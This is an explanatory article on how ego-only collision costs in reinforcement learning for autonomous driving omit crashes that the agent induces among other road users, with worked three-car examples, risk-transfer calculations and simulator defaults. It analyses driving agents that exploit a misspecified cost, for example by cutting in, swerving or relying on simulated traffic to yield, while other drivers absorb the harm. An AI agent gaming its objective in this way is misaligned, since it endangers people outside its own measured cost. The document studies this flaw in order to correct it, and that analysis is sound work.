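# Ego-only collision costs in reinforcement learning for autonomous driving

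## What is a collision cost, and whose collisions can it count?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what followed. Its policy is the rule that turns each situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In autonomous driving, the agent controls one car, the ego vehicle, usually in a simulator, and the other road users are the background traffic. Training is mostly divided into episodes, each a single drive that ends when the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The sum of an episode's rewards is its return, and training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as high as possible.

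A collision cost is a number that the simulator records when a crash happens and that training is meant to keep low. Designers decide how training uses this number and which crashes trigger it. These decisions are independent, so a sophisticated training method can use a cost that omits many of the crashes a bystander would care about.

### A penalty inside the reward

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes the basic collision cost as a term in the reward that is a fixed negative number if there is a collision and zero otherwise. A slow scrape then gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers scale the penalty with the ego vehicle's speed or adjust it for the kind of road user the vehicle hits.

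The agent maximises a total reward that includes both the collision penalty and a reward for progress, so enough progress can outweigh the penalty for a crash. Bista (2026) points out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent facing a penalty of 100 may still choose the collision if it expects to gain more reward than that elsewhere.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues found in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021; journal version 2023) that published driving rewards often had this flaw. They applied eight "sanity checks" to the rewards of 19 driving papers and examined ten of them in detail. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world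 standards hardly apply.

Another check is to calculate how often a car could crash before staying parked would have a higher expected reward than driving. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores −5 and a crash scores −10. Driving and staying parked are then equally good when the share *p* of successful trips satisfies −5 = 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 0.25. Driving therefore has the higher expected reward if more than one trip in four succeeds. For all nine rewards, the break-even crash rate was higher than the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. The lowest was about 2,000 times that estimate.

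Simply raising the penalty can keep a policy from improving. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and if the penalty is very large, it may learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and increase it as the driving improves. Constrained reinforcement learning also adjusts the penalty during training, but by a different rule.

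### A budget outside the reward

In constrained reinforcement learning the simulator keeps two tallies, one for reward and one for cost, and the designer sets a cost budget *d*, the highest expected total cost that a policy may run up. The framework dates from the 1990s. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought it to neural-network policies with a method that keeps each training update close to the limit. They argue that stating constraints can be more convenient than trying to shape all behaviour through the reward. With one cost, the problem is:

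$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, *r* and *c* are the reward and the cost at each time step *t*, and 𝔼 is the average over many episodes driven with that policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, then, ignoring discounting, *J_c* is the probability of crashing on a drive. A budget of 0.01 allows one crash in a hundred drives. The designer sets a tolerable crash rate instead of deciding how many metres of progress a crash is worth.

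The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint back into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier λ is a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. In each round, the agent first improves its driving policy for the current λ. The algorithm then compares the measured cost with the budget and raises λ if the cost was over budget, or lowers it (never below zero) if the cost was under. Bista calls λ a learned price of violating the constraint.

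An exercise in Bista's book shows the effect. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5, and the budget is 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the first policy, even though it exceeds the budget. In the Lagrangian, the first policy scores 90 − 4λ and the second 70 + 3λ, so the second scores higher once λ passes 20/7, or about 2.9. While the agent follows the first policy, its cost is 4 over budget and λ keeps rising towards that point. After the agent switches, its cost is under budget and λ begins to fall, which is why this kind of training can swing back and forth.

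In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wen, Duan and colleagues (2020) applied a cost budget to three cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights. Each collision added 50 to the cost, and the limit was 5. Ignoring discounting and assuming at most one collision per run, this allows about one collision in ten runs. Two constrained methods kept the cost near the limit, while a standard method without the constraint ended at around 30. The Lagrangian form is still used for driving, for example in the motion-planning paper *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025).

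Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a budget constrains only the average, so any particular drive can still go wrong. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that an agent can violate a constraint at one step and still finish the drive under the limit. The policy may also exceed the budget while λ is still adjusting. These problems all concern how well training enforces the cost *c*, and better enforcement would not address a crash that *c* never includes.

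### The ego-only cost

To see which crashes are missing, number the road users: 0 for the ego vehicle and 1 to *n* for everyone else. Let the indicator **1**_{jk}(t) equal 1 if road users *j* and *k* collide at time *t*, and 0 otherwise. A cost that counts every crash in the simulation adds up the indicators over all pairs:

$$c_{\text{all}}(t) = \sum_{0 \le j < k \le n} \mathbf{1}_{jk}(t)$$

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, build their constraint signal in this way, as a sum over all pairs in a team of cooperating agents. An ego-only collision cost keeps just the pairs that include the ego vehicle:

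$$c_{\text{ego}}(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}_{0k}(t)$$

(Fixed objects such as walls can join the list as further values of *k*. Some versions record a single 1 however many objects the car hits.)

Suppose the ego vehicle makes a cut-in, a lane change that puts it closely in front of car 1. Car 1 brakes hard, and car 2 hits it from behind. The indicator **1**₁₂, which appears in the first sum, becomes 1. Every term in the second sum has the index 0, so *c*_ego stays at zero. The same holds for any crash between vehicles *j* and *k* when neither is the ego vehicle.

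Later training does not correct this omission. The crash between the two cars adds nothing to the expected cost, so it does not raise λ. Lowering the budget to zero would not make the crash count either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two policies each have a collision of their own in 1 percent of episodes, under a budget of 2 percent. The first forces its way into gaps and causes a crash behind it in another 4 percent of episodes, while the second waits for a larger gap and causes none. If forcing a gap saves time and saving time increases the reward, constrained training will select the first policy, which is the correct choice under the problem as defined.

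An ego-only cost can still protect other people indirectly. A reckless cut-in also endangers the ego vehicle, and a pile-up that reaches the ego vehicle triggers the cost. The amount of protection depends on how often driving that endangers others also endangers the ego vehicle.

Recent driving papers still define failure around the ego vehicle. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores a planned 3.2-second stretch of driving at −5 if the ego vehicle collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which studies mixed traffic at intersections, estimates potential harm rather than only whether a collision occurs, but it measures that harm by the ego vehicle's own change in velocity. By contrast, the intersection experiment of Wen and colleagues counted a crash between any two of its three cars, because a single policy controlled all of them.

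### What driving rewards have left out

One of the eight checks of Knox and colleagues is for missing attributes, which are outcomes that matter but that the reward does not measure. If two drives differ only in such an outcome, they receive the same score. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier AI safety paper by Amodei and colleagues for the principle that leaving an outcome out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. Their own example is a reward that includes progress but not passenger comfort, which can produce a car that lurches. The same reasoning applies to a reward that does not measure a crash between two other cars.

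Knox and colleagues list effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars among the things a driving reward may need to measure. But none of the ten rewards they set out in full has a term for a crash between other vehicles, and two have no collision term at all.

They treat a missing attribute as a warning that calls for a closer look, along with redundant attributes, incomplete descriptions of the training problem, and tuning by trial and error. The other four checks identify definite faults: a preference for crashing over parking, too much tolerance of risk, loopholes that an agent can learn to exploit, and bonuses for driving habits rather than results. Thirteen of the 19 papers had bonuses or penalties of this last kind, such as a penalty for changing lanes. All eight research teams that explained how they had arrived at their reward said they had adjusted it by trial and error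 until the agent drove acceptably. This corrects only the faults a designer notices, and a designer watching the ego vehicle can easily miss a crash behind it.

The papers in that sample date from 2017 to 2020, so the counts describe past practice, but later reviews found many of the same habits. Abouelazm and colleagues report that most of the rewards they examined add their terms together with no order of priority, and that the only method they could find for validating a driving reward was the Knox checks, which people have to do by hand. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) treats their survey as confirmation of the earlier findings. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, adds that researchers seldom analyse how reward design affects overall traffic flow. That remark concerns efficiency, not crashes, but it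 points to the same habit of looking mainly at one car.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes effects on surrounding traffic among the attributes of good driving, but warns that too many reward terms make tuning harder and give the agent conflicting signals. This is a fair objection to adding other people's crashes to a reward that already has many terms. It applies less to a separate cost with its own budget, because nobody has to weigh a crash against comfort or speed, though someone must still decide which crashes the cost should cover.

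### Four scopes for a collision cost

Counting every crash in the simulation would be too broad, because the agent would be penalized for distant collisions it had nothing to do with. The table applies the four practical scopes to two cases. In the first, the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light when another car hits it from behind. In the second, two other cars collide after the ego vehicle cuts in.

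| Scope | What triggers the cost | Rear-end hit on the waiting ego vehicle | Crash between two others after the cut-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any ego contact | The ego vehicle collides with anything | Counts | Does not count |
| At-fault ego contact | The ego vehicle collides, and a rule assigns the collision to it | Does not count | Does not count |
| Breach of a driving duty | The ego vehicle breaks a rule of safe driving, with or without contact | Does not count | Counts if the cut-in broke the rule |
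| All crashes the ego vehicle caused | A crash, with or without the ego vehicle in it, that different driving by the ego vehicle would have prevented | Counts only if the comparison driver would have avoided it | Counts if the comparison driver would have avoided it |

The first row is the ego-only cost. The at-fault cost in the second row is fairer to the agent because it doesn't penalize the agent for other drivers' mistakes. However, it counts only a subset of the crashes counted in the first row, so it also leaves out any crash in which the ego vehicle had no contact.

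A duty-based cost is triggered by the manoeuvre rather than the damage. The best-known set of such duties is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which defines safe distances and required responses. Abouelazm and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no leading reinforcement learning approach to driving that used RSS. A duty-based cost can count a dangerous cut-in even if the cars behind stop in time, but it can also leave out a crash that follows from a lawful manoeuvre.

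Only the last scope includes every induced crash, meaning a crash among other road users that would not have happened if the ego vehicle had driven differently. It also needs the most information. A contact sensor on the ego vehicle is enough for the first scope, and a rule applied to recorded positions and speeds can be enough for the next two. To show that the ego vehicle caused a crash, the simulator has to replay the same scene with a different driver in the ego vehicle, and someone has to choose that driver. If the comparison driver would also have cut in, the crash behind the ego vehicle does not count.

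## How can a car cause a crash that its own cost never records?

A driver who changes lanes leaves less room for the driver behind. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, studied the most direct danger, that the car behind will hit the one that has just moved over. They extracted 403,581 lane changes from recordings of everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In 173,692, about 43 percent, the car behind was faster, so the gap was shrinking as the other car crossed the line. Most lane changes left comfortable room, and very short gaps were rare.

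An ego-only cost does record the crash when the ego vehicle moves into another car's lane and that car hits it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes such cases in simulation. In some tests, the ego vehicle merged onto a main road and left an approaching car too little space to brake. In others, it changed lanes and then stopped behind the car in front, and the approaching car failed to stop behind it.

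A car's own cost does not record a crash when the driver approaching it brakes in time but the next driver back does not. In *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2025) explain that a driver who cannot see past the car in front starts to respond only after that car has begun to brake. These delays accumulate down the line of traffic, so the driver nearest the hazard may stop safely while someone further back crashes. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues add that safety analyses typically overlook these chain effects.

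### A cut-in and three cars

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h) and cuts in 24 m ahead of car B, which is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Car C follows 10 m behind B, also at 30 m/s. All gaps are bumper to bumper.

B's driver takes 1 s to react, during which B gains 10 m on the ego vehicle and the gap falls to 14 m. B then brakes at 5 m/s² for 2 s, slowing to 20 m/s. It gains another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m while braking and ends up following 4 m behind the ego vehicle.

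C's driver starts to brake 1.5 s after B does, at 6 m/s². This is harder braking than B's, but it comes too late:

| Time after the cut-in | Event | Speed of B | Speed of C | Gap from ego vehicle to B | Gap from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Ego vehicle cuts in | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 24 m | 10 m |
| 1.0 s | B starts braking | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 14 m | 10 m |
| 2.5 s | C starts braking | 22.5 m/s | 30 m/s | 4.6 m | 4.4 m |
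| 3.0 s | B reaches 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 27 m/s | 4 m | 0.75 m |
| 3.1 s | C hits B | 20 m/s | 26.3 m/s | 4 m | 0 m |

The last row comes from solving for the moment when the remaining gap closes. If *s* is the time since B reached 20 m/s, the gap between B and C is

$$0.75 - 7s + 3s^2$$

which reaches zero at *s* ≈ 0.11 s. C is then travelling 7 − 6*s* ≈ 6.3 m/s faster than B.

The ego-only cost for this drive is zero unless the collision pushes B into the ego vehicle. If B and C have the same mass and move off together, the impact adds about 3.2 m/s to B's speed. If B brakes at 5 m/s², it closes only about 1 m of the 4 m gap to the ego vehicle. If B doesn't brake, it reaches the ego vehicle in about 1.3 s, and the cost records a collision. Whether the ego vehicle incurs a cost for this cut-in can thus depend on whether B's driver brakes after the crash.

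We can find the gap C needed by comparing both cars with a point that moves at a steady 20 m/s from the moment B starts braking. B gains 10 m on that point while slowing to 20 m/s. C gains 15 m during its driver's 1.5 s delay and 10²/(2 × 6) ≈ 8.3 m while braking, for a total of 23.3 m. C therefore closes on B by 13.3 m, and would not have hit B if the starting gap had been larger than that.

If B had braked at only 3.75 m/s², the same method gives a gain of 13.3 m on the marker instead of 10 m, and C's 10 m gap would have been just enough. To brake that gently and still end up 4 m behind the ego vehicle, B needed a gap of 10 + 13.3 + 4 = 27.3 m at the cut-in, but the ego vehicle left only 24 m. If the ego vehicle had left about 3.5 m more room, or cut in at B's speed, the two cars behind it would not have crashed.

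B's delay matters for the same reason. If B had reacted instantly, braking at 2.5 m/s² would have left the same 4 m gap, and C would have had time to slow down. Because B's driver reacted a second late, B had to brake twice as hard, and C had to respond to that.

### Sudden braking and blocked lanes

Besides cutting in, the ego vehicle can start the chain by braking hard in its own lane. The car behind may stop just short of it, only to be hit by the next car. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated emergency braking on a highway with traffic averaging 130 km/h. They assumed that an unassisted driver takes 2.5 s to respond and that a driver with a sensor-based warning takes 0.85 s, including the time the sensors need to detect the braking. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver responds.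 At 130 km/h, that is about 90 m for the unassisted driver and 31 m for the driver with the warning.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, list "phantom" braking, in which an automated car slows for no real hazard, among the burdens that such cars can place on other road users. They argue more generally that a car may be safe in the narrow sense that it doesn't crash into things, while making the road more dangerous for everyone else.

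Another of their examples is a car that stops in its lane because its software is unsure what to do next. Drivers who come up behind it have to brake or pull out, and one who pulls out may hit a car in the next lane. An ego-only cost would record a driver hitting the ego vehicle from behind, but not the collision in the next lane, because the ego vehicle isn't involved in it. Stopping can also do harm without a collision. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by the San Francisco fire department of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, though nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person.

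### When training rewards moving the risk

So far the ego vehicle has harmed others without gaining any safety for itself. A worse case arises when the action that protects the ego vehicle is the one that endangers someone else. Suppose an obstacle appears ahead and the agent can either brake or swerve into the next lane. The following probabilities are invented:

| Action | Ego vehicle hits something | Others crash as a result | Expected crashes per 100 encounters |
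|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5% | 1% | 6 |
| Swerve | 2% | 10% | 12 |

Swerving doubles the expected number of crashes compared with braking, but an ego-only cost counts only crashes involving the agent's own car. The chance of such a crash is 5 percent if the agent brakes and 2 percent if it swerves, so it learns to swerve.

Raising the collision penalty to improve safety makes this problem worse. If each ego collision subtracts *P* points from the reward, swerving saves 0.03*P* points on average. Suppose braking earns 5 points more than swerving for other reasons, such as staying in lane. With a penalty of 100, swerving saves only 3 points, so the agent brakes. Raising the penalty to 1,000 increases the saving to 30 points, so the agent swerves and the number of crashes doubles.

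A cost budget can have the same effect. If the budget allows ego collisions in 6 percent of these encounters, the agent may either brake or swerve. If the designer tightens it to 3 percent, the agent can no longer always brake, even though braking has the lower total risk. It may still always swerve, and if it mixes the two actions, it must swerve at least two times in three.

The preference for swerving can reverse even if crashes among others count for less than ego collisions. Let a crash among others cost *w* times as much as an ego collision. Braking then has an expected cost of 5 + *w* per 100 encounters and swerving 2 + 10*w*, so braking has the lower expected cost once *w* exceeds one third. The threshold depends on the numbers chosen, but an ego-only cost sets *w* to zero, so any reduction in the ego vehicle's own risk outweighs any amount of risk to others.

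Koopman and Widen treat risk transfer as a safety problem in its own right. They imagine a driving system that reduces total road deaths but increases the death rate among emergency workers at crash scenes, and they expect some of the people affected to find this unacceptable. The car in the swerving example transfers risk without any net benefit.

The ego vehicle can sometimes escape a dangerous situation by shifting the danger to other people, who usually have to brake or steer out of the way. Not every manoeuvre allows this, since driving that endangers others often endangers the ego vehicle too.

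### Planning on other drivers to yield

Cars that plan around other people's reactions were designed to solve the problem of overly cautious driving. A traditional planner predicts where other drivers will go and keeps out of their way, so it can wait a very long time to merge into heavy traffic. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, observed that the automated car's movements change what other drivers do. A planner can therefore choose movements partly for their effect on other drivers.

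Their method treats the encounter as a game with a leader and a follower. Write *u_R* for the automated car's planned actions, *u_H* for the human driver's, and *C_R* and *C_H* for the costs that each tries to keep low. (These are broad driving costs that can include lost time and discomfort as well as collisions.) The planner first works out the human's best reply to each possible plan, and then picks the plan that turns out best for the automated car once the human has replied:

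$$u_H^*(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R\big(u_R,\, u_H^*(u_R)\big)$$

Sadigh and colleagues estimated the human driver's objective from examples of people driving. Using this estimate, the car produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed by hand. It merged in front of a human to make them slow down or to reach its own goal sooner, blocked two lanes so that the human moved to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the human would go first. In some of these tests, the designers had explicitly rewarded the car for changing the human's speed or position. A simulator study suggested that real people also respond in the intended direction.

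In the three-car example, the planner correctly predicts that B will brake if the ego vehicle cuts in. The plan saves time, and its collision cost is zero because B's braking prevents contact. If the model contains only the ego vehicle and one human driver, the calculation leaves out C.

Sadigh argues in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this research, that such planning makes automated cars more assertive, more efficient and in many settings safer. This is plausible, since human drivers negotiate for space all the time, and a car that never merges can hold up traffic or stop in an awkward place. The method also does not require a selfish objective, because the designer can include anything in *C_R*. But a planner that is good at influencing people becomes a problem when its objective leaves out the costs to those people.

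An agent trained by reinforcement learning can pick up the same habit without an explicit model of human drivers. Many simulators move the background traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each car's acceleration from its speed *v* and the gap *s* to the car in front:

$$\text{acceleration} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} - a\,(s^*/s)^{2}$$

Here *a* is the car's maximum acceleration, *v*₀ its desired speed and *s*\* the gap it tries to keep, while δ controls how acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. A cut-in shortens the actual gap, *s*. If it halves *s* and *s*\* stays the same, the last term quadruples and the car behind brakes. An agent that cuts in thousands of times learns that the car behind makes room whenever it does so.

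In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) warn that agents trained in traffic that follows a formula can learn to exploit its regularities instead of learning to drive among different kinds of people. They also found a related weakness in agents trained by self-play, where the same policy controls every car. In 1,000 highly interactive scenes, one of these agents scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars driven by its own policy and 46.7 among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model. A scene scores zero if the agent has an at-fault collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, so the difference is not a count of crashes. It does show how much the agent depended on the behaviour of the drivers it trained with.

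Prediction models can overestimate other drivers' cooperation in the same way. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, note that models that forecast all the cars in a scene jointly assume idealised cooperation, and that their plan for the ego vehicle becomes unreliable when another driver doesn't cooperate as assumed. In a merging test in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), two planners overestimated the chance that an approaching car would yield, and collided. The paper's proposed planner first made small probing movements, observed how neighbouring drivers responded, and completed the merge.

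An ego-only cost helps to correct that kind of overconfidence. If the other driver does not yield, the ego vehicle crashes and incurs the cost, so the agent learns to be more careful about whom it pushes in front of. The cost does not correct the agent when the driver yields and a third party suffers. Better predictions of B's behaviour can make this problem worse, because they let the agent cut in closer to B without being hit.

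### Courtesy, and whom it covers

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, saw this coming. As planners get better at predicting and influencing people, they argued, it matters more what the planner is trying to achieve. They called a car that considers only its own safety and driving quality selfish, and added a courtesy term to its cost:

$$C_R = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

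*C_H* is the human driver's cost under the car's plan, and *C_H*^alt is what that cost would have been in some alternative situation. The weight λ_c sets how much the difference counts and is fixed, unlike the multiplier λ in constrained training. The car is penalized only for making the human worse off than in the alternative. It gets no reward for making them better off and no penalty for trouble they would have had anyway.

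The choice of alternative can change who goes first. Sun and colleagues tried three: the automated car is absent, it does everything it can to help the human, or it carries on as before. In one test, the human was turning right as the automated car approached from the left. If the car had carried on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so with that alternative the courteous car went first. With either of the other two, it slowed down and let the human turn.

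In simulated lane changes, the selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human driver brake. As λ_c increased, the car left more room, until the human could keep a steady speed. When the human started out faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. Sun and colleagues also fitted costs with and without the courtesy term to 100 human lane changes on a Californian highway, then tested both on 53 others. The version with courtesy produced paths closer to those of the real drivers and left larger gaps for the driver behind, which suggests that people take some account of the drivers they merge in front of.

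In the three-car example, a courtesy term for B would probably help C as well. B's hard braking would raise the plan's cost, so the ego vehicle would leave a larger gap or wait. But C would benefit only because its interests happened to match B's. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term covered one human driver, and they acknowledge that being courteous to many people at once is harder.

In one test by Sun and colleagues, the automated car's lane was blocked, and it had to use the oncoming lane to get past. A human driver was approaching in that lane, and another car was following the automated car. With a high enough courtesy weight, the automated car backed up to block the car behind it so that the human could pass undisturbed. Its cost included the effect on the oncoming driver but not on the driver behind. The researchers say that this behavior may not be practical on a real road.

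### Was it C's fault?

One objection to the three-car example is that C was tailgating. At 30 m/s, a gap of 10 m is a third of a second, far less than C's driver needed to react. According to this objection, a driver following that closely would have hit B eventually, so the ego vehicle should not be held responsible.

C was too close, but a change by any one of the three drivers would have prevented the crash. It would not have happened if C had started more than 13.3 m behind B. It would also not have happened if the ego vehicle had left a gap of 28 m, or if B had reacted in half a second, provided that B then braked more gently. C therefore caused the crash, but so did the ego vehicle in the sense that matters for an induced crash, because different driving by the ego vehicle would have avoided it.

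Koopman and Widen similarly propose a definition of loss that does not depend on who is to blame. They also doubt that blaming another party will prevent the next incident. This point carries some weight in training, because the algorithm can improve only the agent's driving. Real roads have tailgaters, and an agent that never sees the results of cutting in front of one has no reason to leave more room.

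However, causing a crash is not enough to justify a cost. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes hard because a child has run into the road, B stops in time, and C hits B. The braking caused this crash as much as the cut-in caused the earlier one, yet nobody would want an agent to learn not to brake for the child. To assign a cost to the cut-in but not to the emergency stop, a designer needs a rule that distinguishes them. The rule might be based on what a reasonable driver would have done in the ego vehicle's place, or on duties, as in responsibility-sensitive safety. Under ordinary settings, both the cut-in gap and C's following distance would be too short by the standards of responsibility-sensitive safety.

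## What do current training setups count, and could they reveal an induced crash?

An induced crash can influence training only if the simulated traffic can produce it and the cost includes it. None of the costs examined here penalizes the agent for a crash between two other cars, and much of the simulated traffic could hardly produce one.

### The costs in use

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) presents a lightweight open-source simulator that generates road networks and fills them with traffic. The simulator's documentation page *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information* gives the default settings. On generated roads, the agent earns about 1 point per metre of progress and 10 points for arriving, and it loses 5 points for hitting a vehicle or an object. In scenes taken from recorded traffic, it earns 5 points for arriving and loses 1 for a crash. Constrained training can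 also use a separate safety cost of 1 per crash.

The code sets these numbers by checking whether the vehicle that the agent controls has hit something. The physics engine gives every object a solid body, so background cars can also collide with each other. The code does not check those cars, so their crashes change neither the agent's reward nor its cost.

When the agent itself crashes, the drive also ends, which usually loses it more points than the penalty does. If it crashes with 200 m left, it misses out on about 200 points for progress and 10 for arriving, on top of the 5-point penalty. After a crash between two other cars, the drive continues and the agent can still earn those points.

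Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, made this early ending the main punishment. Their reward at each time step is:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

Here *RC_t* is the percentage of the route that the car covered in that step. The factors *p_t*, between 0 and 1, reduce the reward for lesser faults such as speeding. *T* is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light. An agent that crashes after 40 percent of its route loses 1 point directly and up to 60 more because the drive ends. If it instead makes two other cars crash at that point in the route, it can still earn those 60 points.

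Jaeger and colleagues trained agents in two simulators. CARLA, which renders towns and highways in 3D, counts any contact against the agent, even when another car hits it from behind. Being hit by cars running red lights was one of the agent's two main failures there. nuPlan builds its scenes from recorded drives, and its score counts only collisions that a rule attributes to the ego vehicle.

Teams that train in CARLA mostly design their own rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, which covers about 100 papers on training a single agent in CARLA, lists success rate, collision rate, lane deviation and driving score as the most common performance measures. None of these separately counts crashes among other cars.

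Training rules can also create a danger that the cost does not count. Roach, a popular earlier agent for CARLA, has to change lanes at points that a route planner picks in advance, because straying 3.5 m from the planned lane ends the drive. If another car is in the way, Roach has to stop and wait, even on a highway. Jaeger and colleagues warn that stopping this way can cause rear-end collisions. The cost includes a collision if the car behind hits Roach, but not if that car stops in time and a third car hits it.

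*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses a single policy to drive up to 64 cars in each scene. Each car gains 1 point for reaching its goal within about 9 seconds, and loses 0.75 for each collision and 0.75 for each time it leaves the road. Only the cars that touch are penalized for a collision, and they can keep driving afterwards. A car that incurs one collision penalty and still reaches its goal therefore finishes with 0.25 points, more than the 0 it would get for staying put.

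Cornelisse and colleagues report the share of all controlled cars in a scene that collided with anything. The average was 0.44 percent over 10,000 scenes that the policy had not trained on. This figure includes crashes that did not involve the ego vehicle, or any other chosen car, but it does not show who caused them.

### Recorded traffic

In log replay, all the other cars repeat the recorded movements of real cars. If the ego vehicle cuts in, the car behind doesn't brake or swerve in response.

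Recorded cars therefore collide with each other only if they did so in the recording, and Cornelisse and colleagues note that the human drivers in their dataset rarely or never crashed. Take the cost *c*_all, which counts every crash in the simulation, and the ego-only cost *c*_ego. If each run has a fixed length, their expected totals under a policy π differ by a constant:

$$J_{\text{all}}(\pi) = J_{\text{ego}}(\pi) + K$$

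*K* is the number of crashes between other cars in the recordings, and the agent's driving cannot change it. Because replayed traffic cannot include a crash that the agent induces, replacing the ego-only cost with one that counts every crash would not change the ranking of policies under log replay.

Log replay does penalize forced gaps in another way. In the three-car example, the ego vehicle cut in 24 m ahead of car B at 20 m/s, while B was travelling at 30 m/s. A recorded B would keep its speed and hit the ego vehicle after 2.4 s. The ego-only cost would count this collision, although most real drivers would avoid it by braking. Training this way discourages the agent from relying on others to yield, but it may also make the agent too cautious to merge in heavy traffic. This deterrent may disappear if the cost excludes hits from behind.

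Some recent methods train on recordings without any simulator. *Beyond Policy Support*, from October 2026, compares each path it considers for the ego vehicle with the recorded movements of everyone else. It also adds a penalty that bears on forced reactions. Let τ_a be the recorded movements of the other road users, τ_e the recorded path of the ego vehicle, τ̂_e the new path and *s* the scene. The penalty depends on the quantity

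$$\Delta_I = \log \frac{p(\tau_a \mid s, \tau_e)}{p(\tau_a \mid s, \hat{\tau}_e)}$$

Δ_I is large when the other drivers would have been unlikely to move as they did if the ego vehicle had taken the new path. Suppose B held a steady speed in the recording. If drivers do that 60 percent of the time when nobody cuts in, but only 6 percent of the time when somebody does, Δ_I is log 10, or about 2.3. Training lowers the new path's score by the amount that Δ_I exceeds a set tolerance.

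This can discourage a cut-in that would force B to brake, but it could also discourage a courteous manoeuvre that would let B speed up, because it measures how much the interaction differs from the recording, not whether anyone is harmed. On a set of difficult nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic, the full method scored 72.87 out of 100, against 70.07 for reward-driven training without its constraints. That score rates only the ego vehicle's driving, so it does not show whether the penalty prevented crashes involving other road users.

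### Traffic that follows a formula

Reactive traffic can brake for the ego vehicle, so in principle one car's braking can lead to a crash further back. In practice, the usual formula for such traffic, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), makes that unlikely. In its standard version, the gap that a car wants to keep is:

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here *s*₀ is the minimum gap, *v* the car's speed, *T* the target time gap to the car in front, and Δ*v* the speed at which the car is approaching the one in front. The constants *a* and *b* are the car's acceleration and comfortable braking. Distelzweig and colleagues set *s*₀ to 1 m, *T* to 1.5 s, *a* to 1 m/s² and *b* to 2 m/s².

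Two features of this model would have prevented the crash between B and C. C was following B at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m, while the IDM's desired gap with these settings is 46 m at that speed. C's driver also started to brake 1.5 s after B, whereas an IDM car recalculates its acceleration at every simulation step, typically every 0.1 s. If C had started braking 0.1 s after B, and as hard as B, the 10 m gap would have shrunk by only 1 m.

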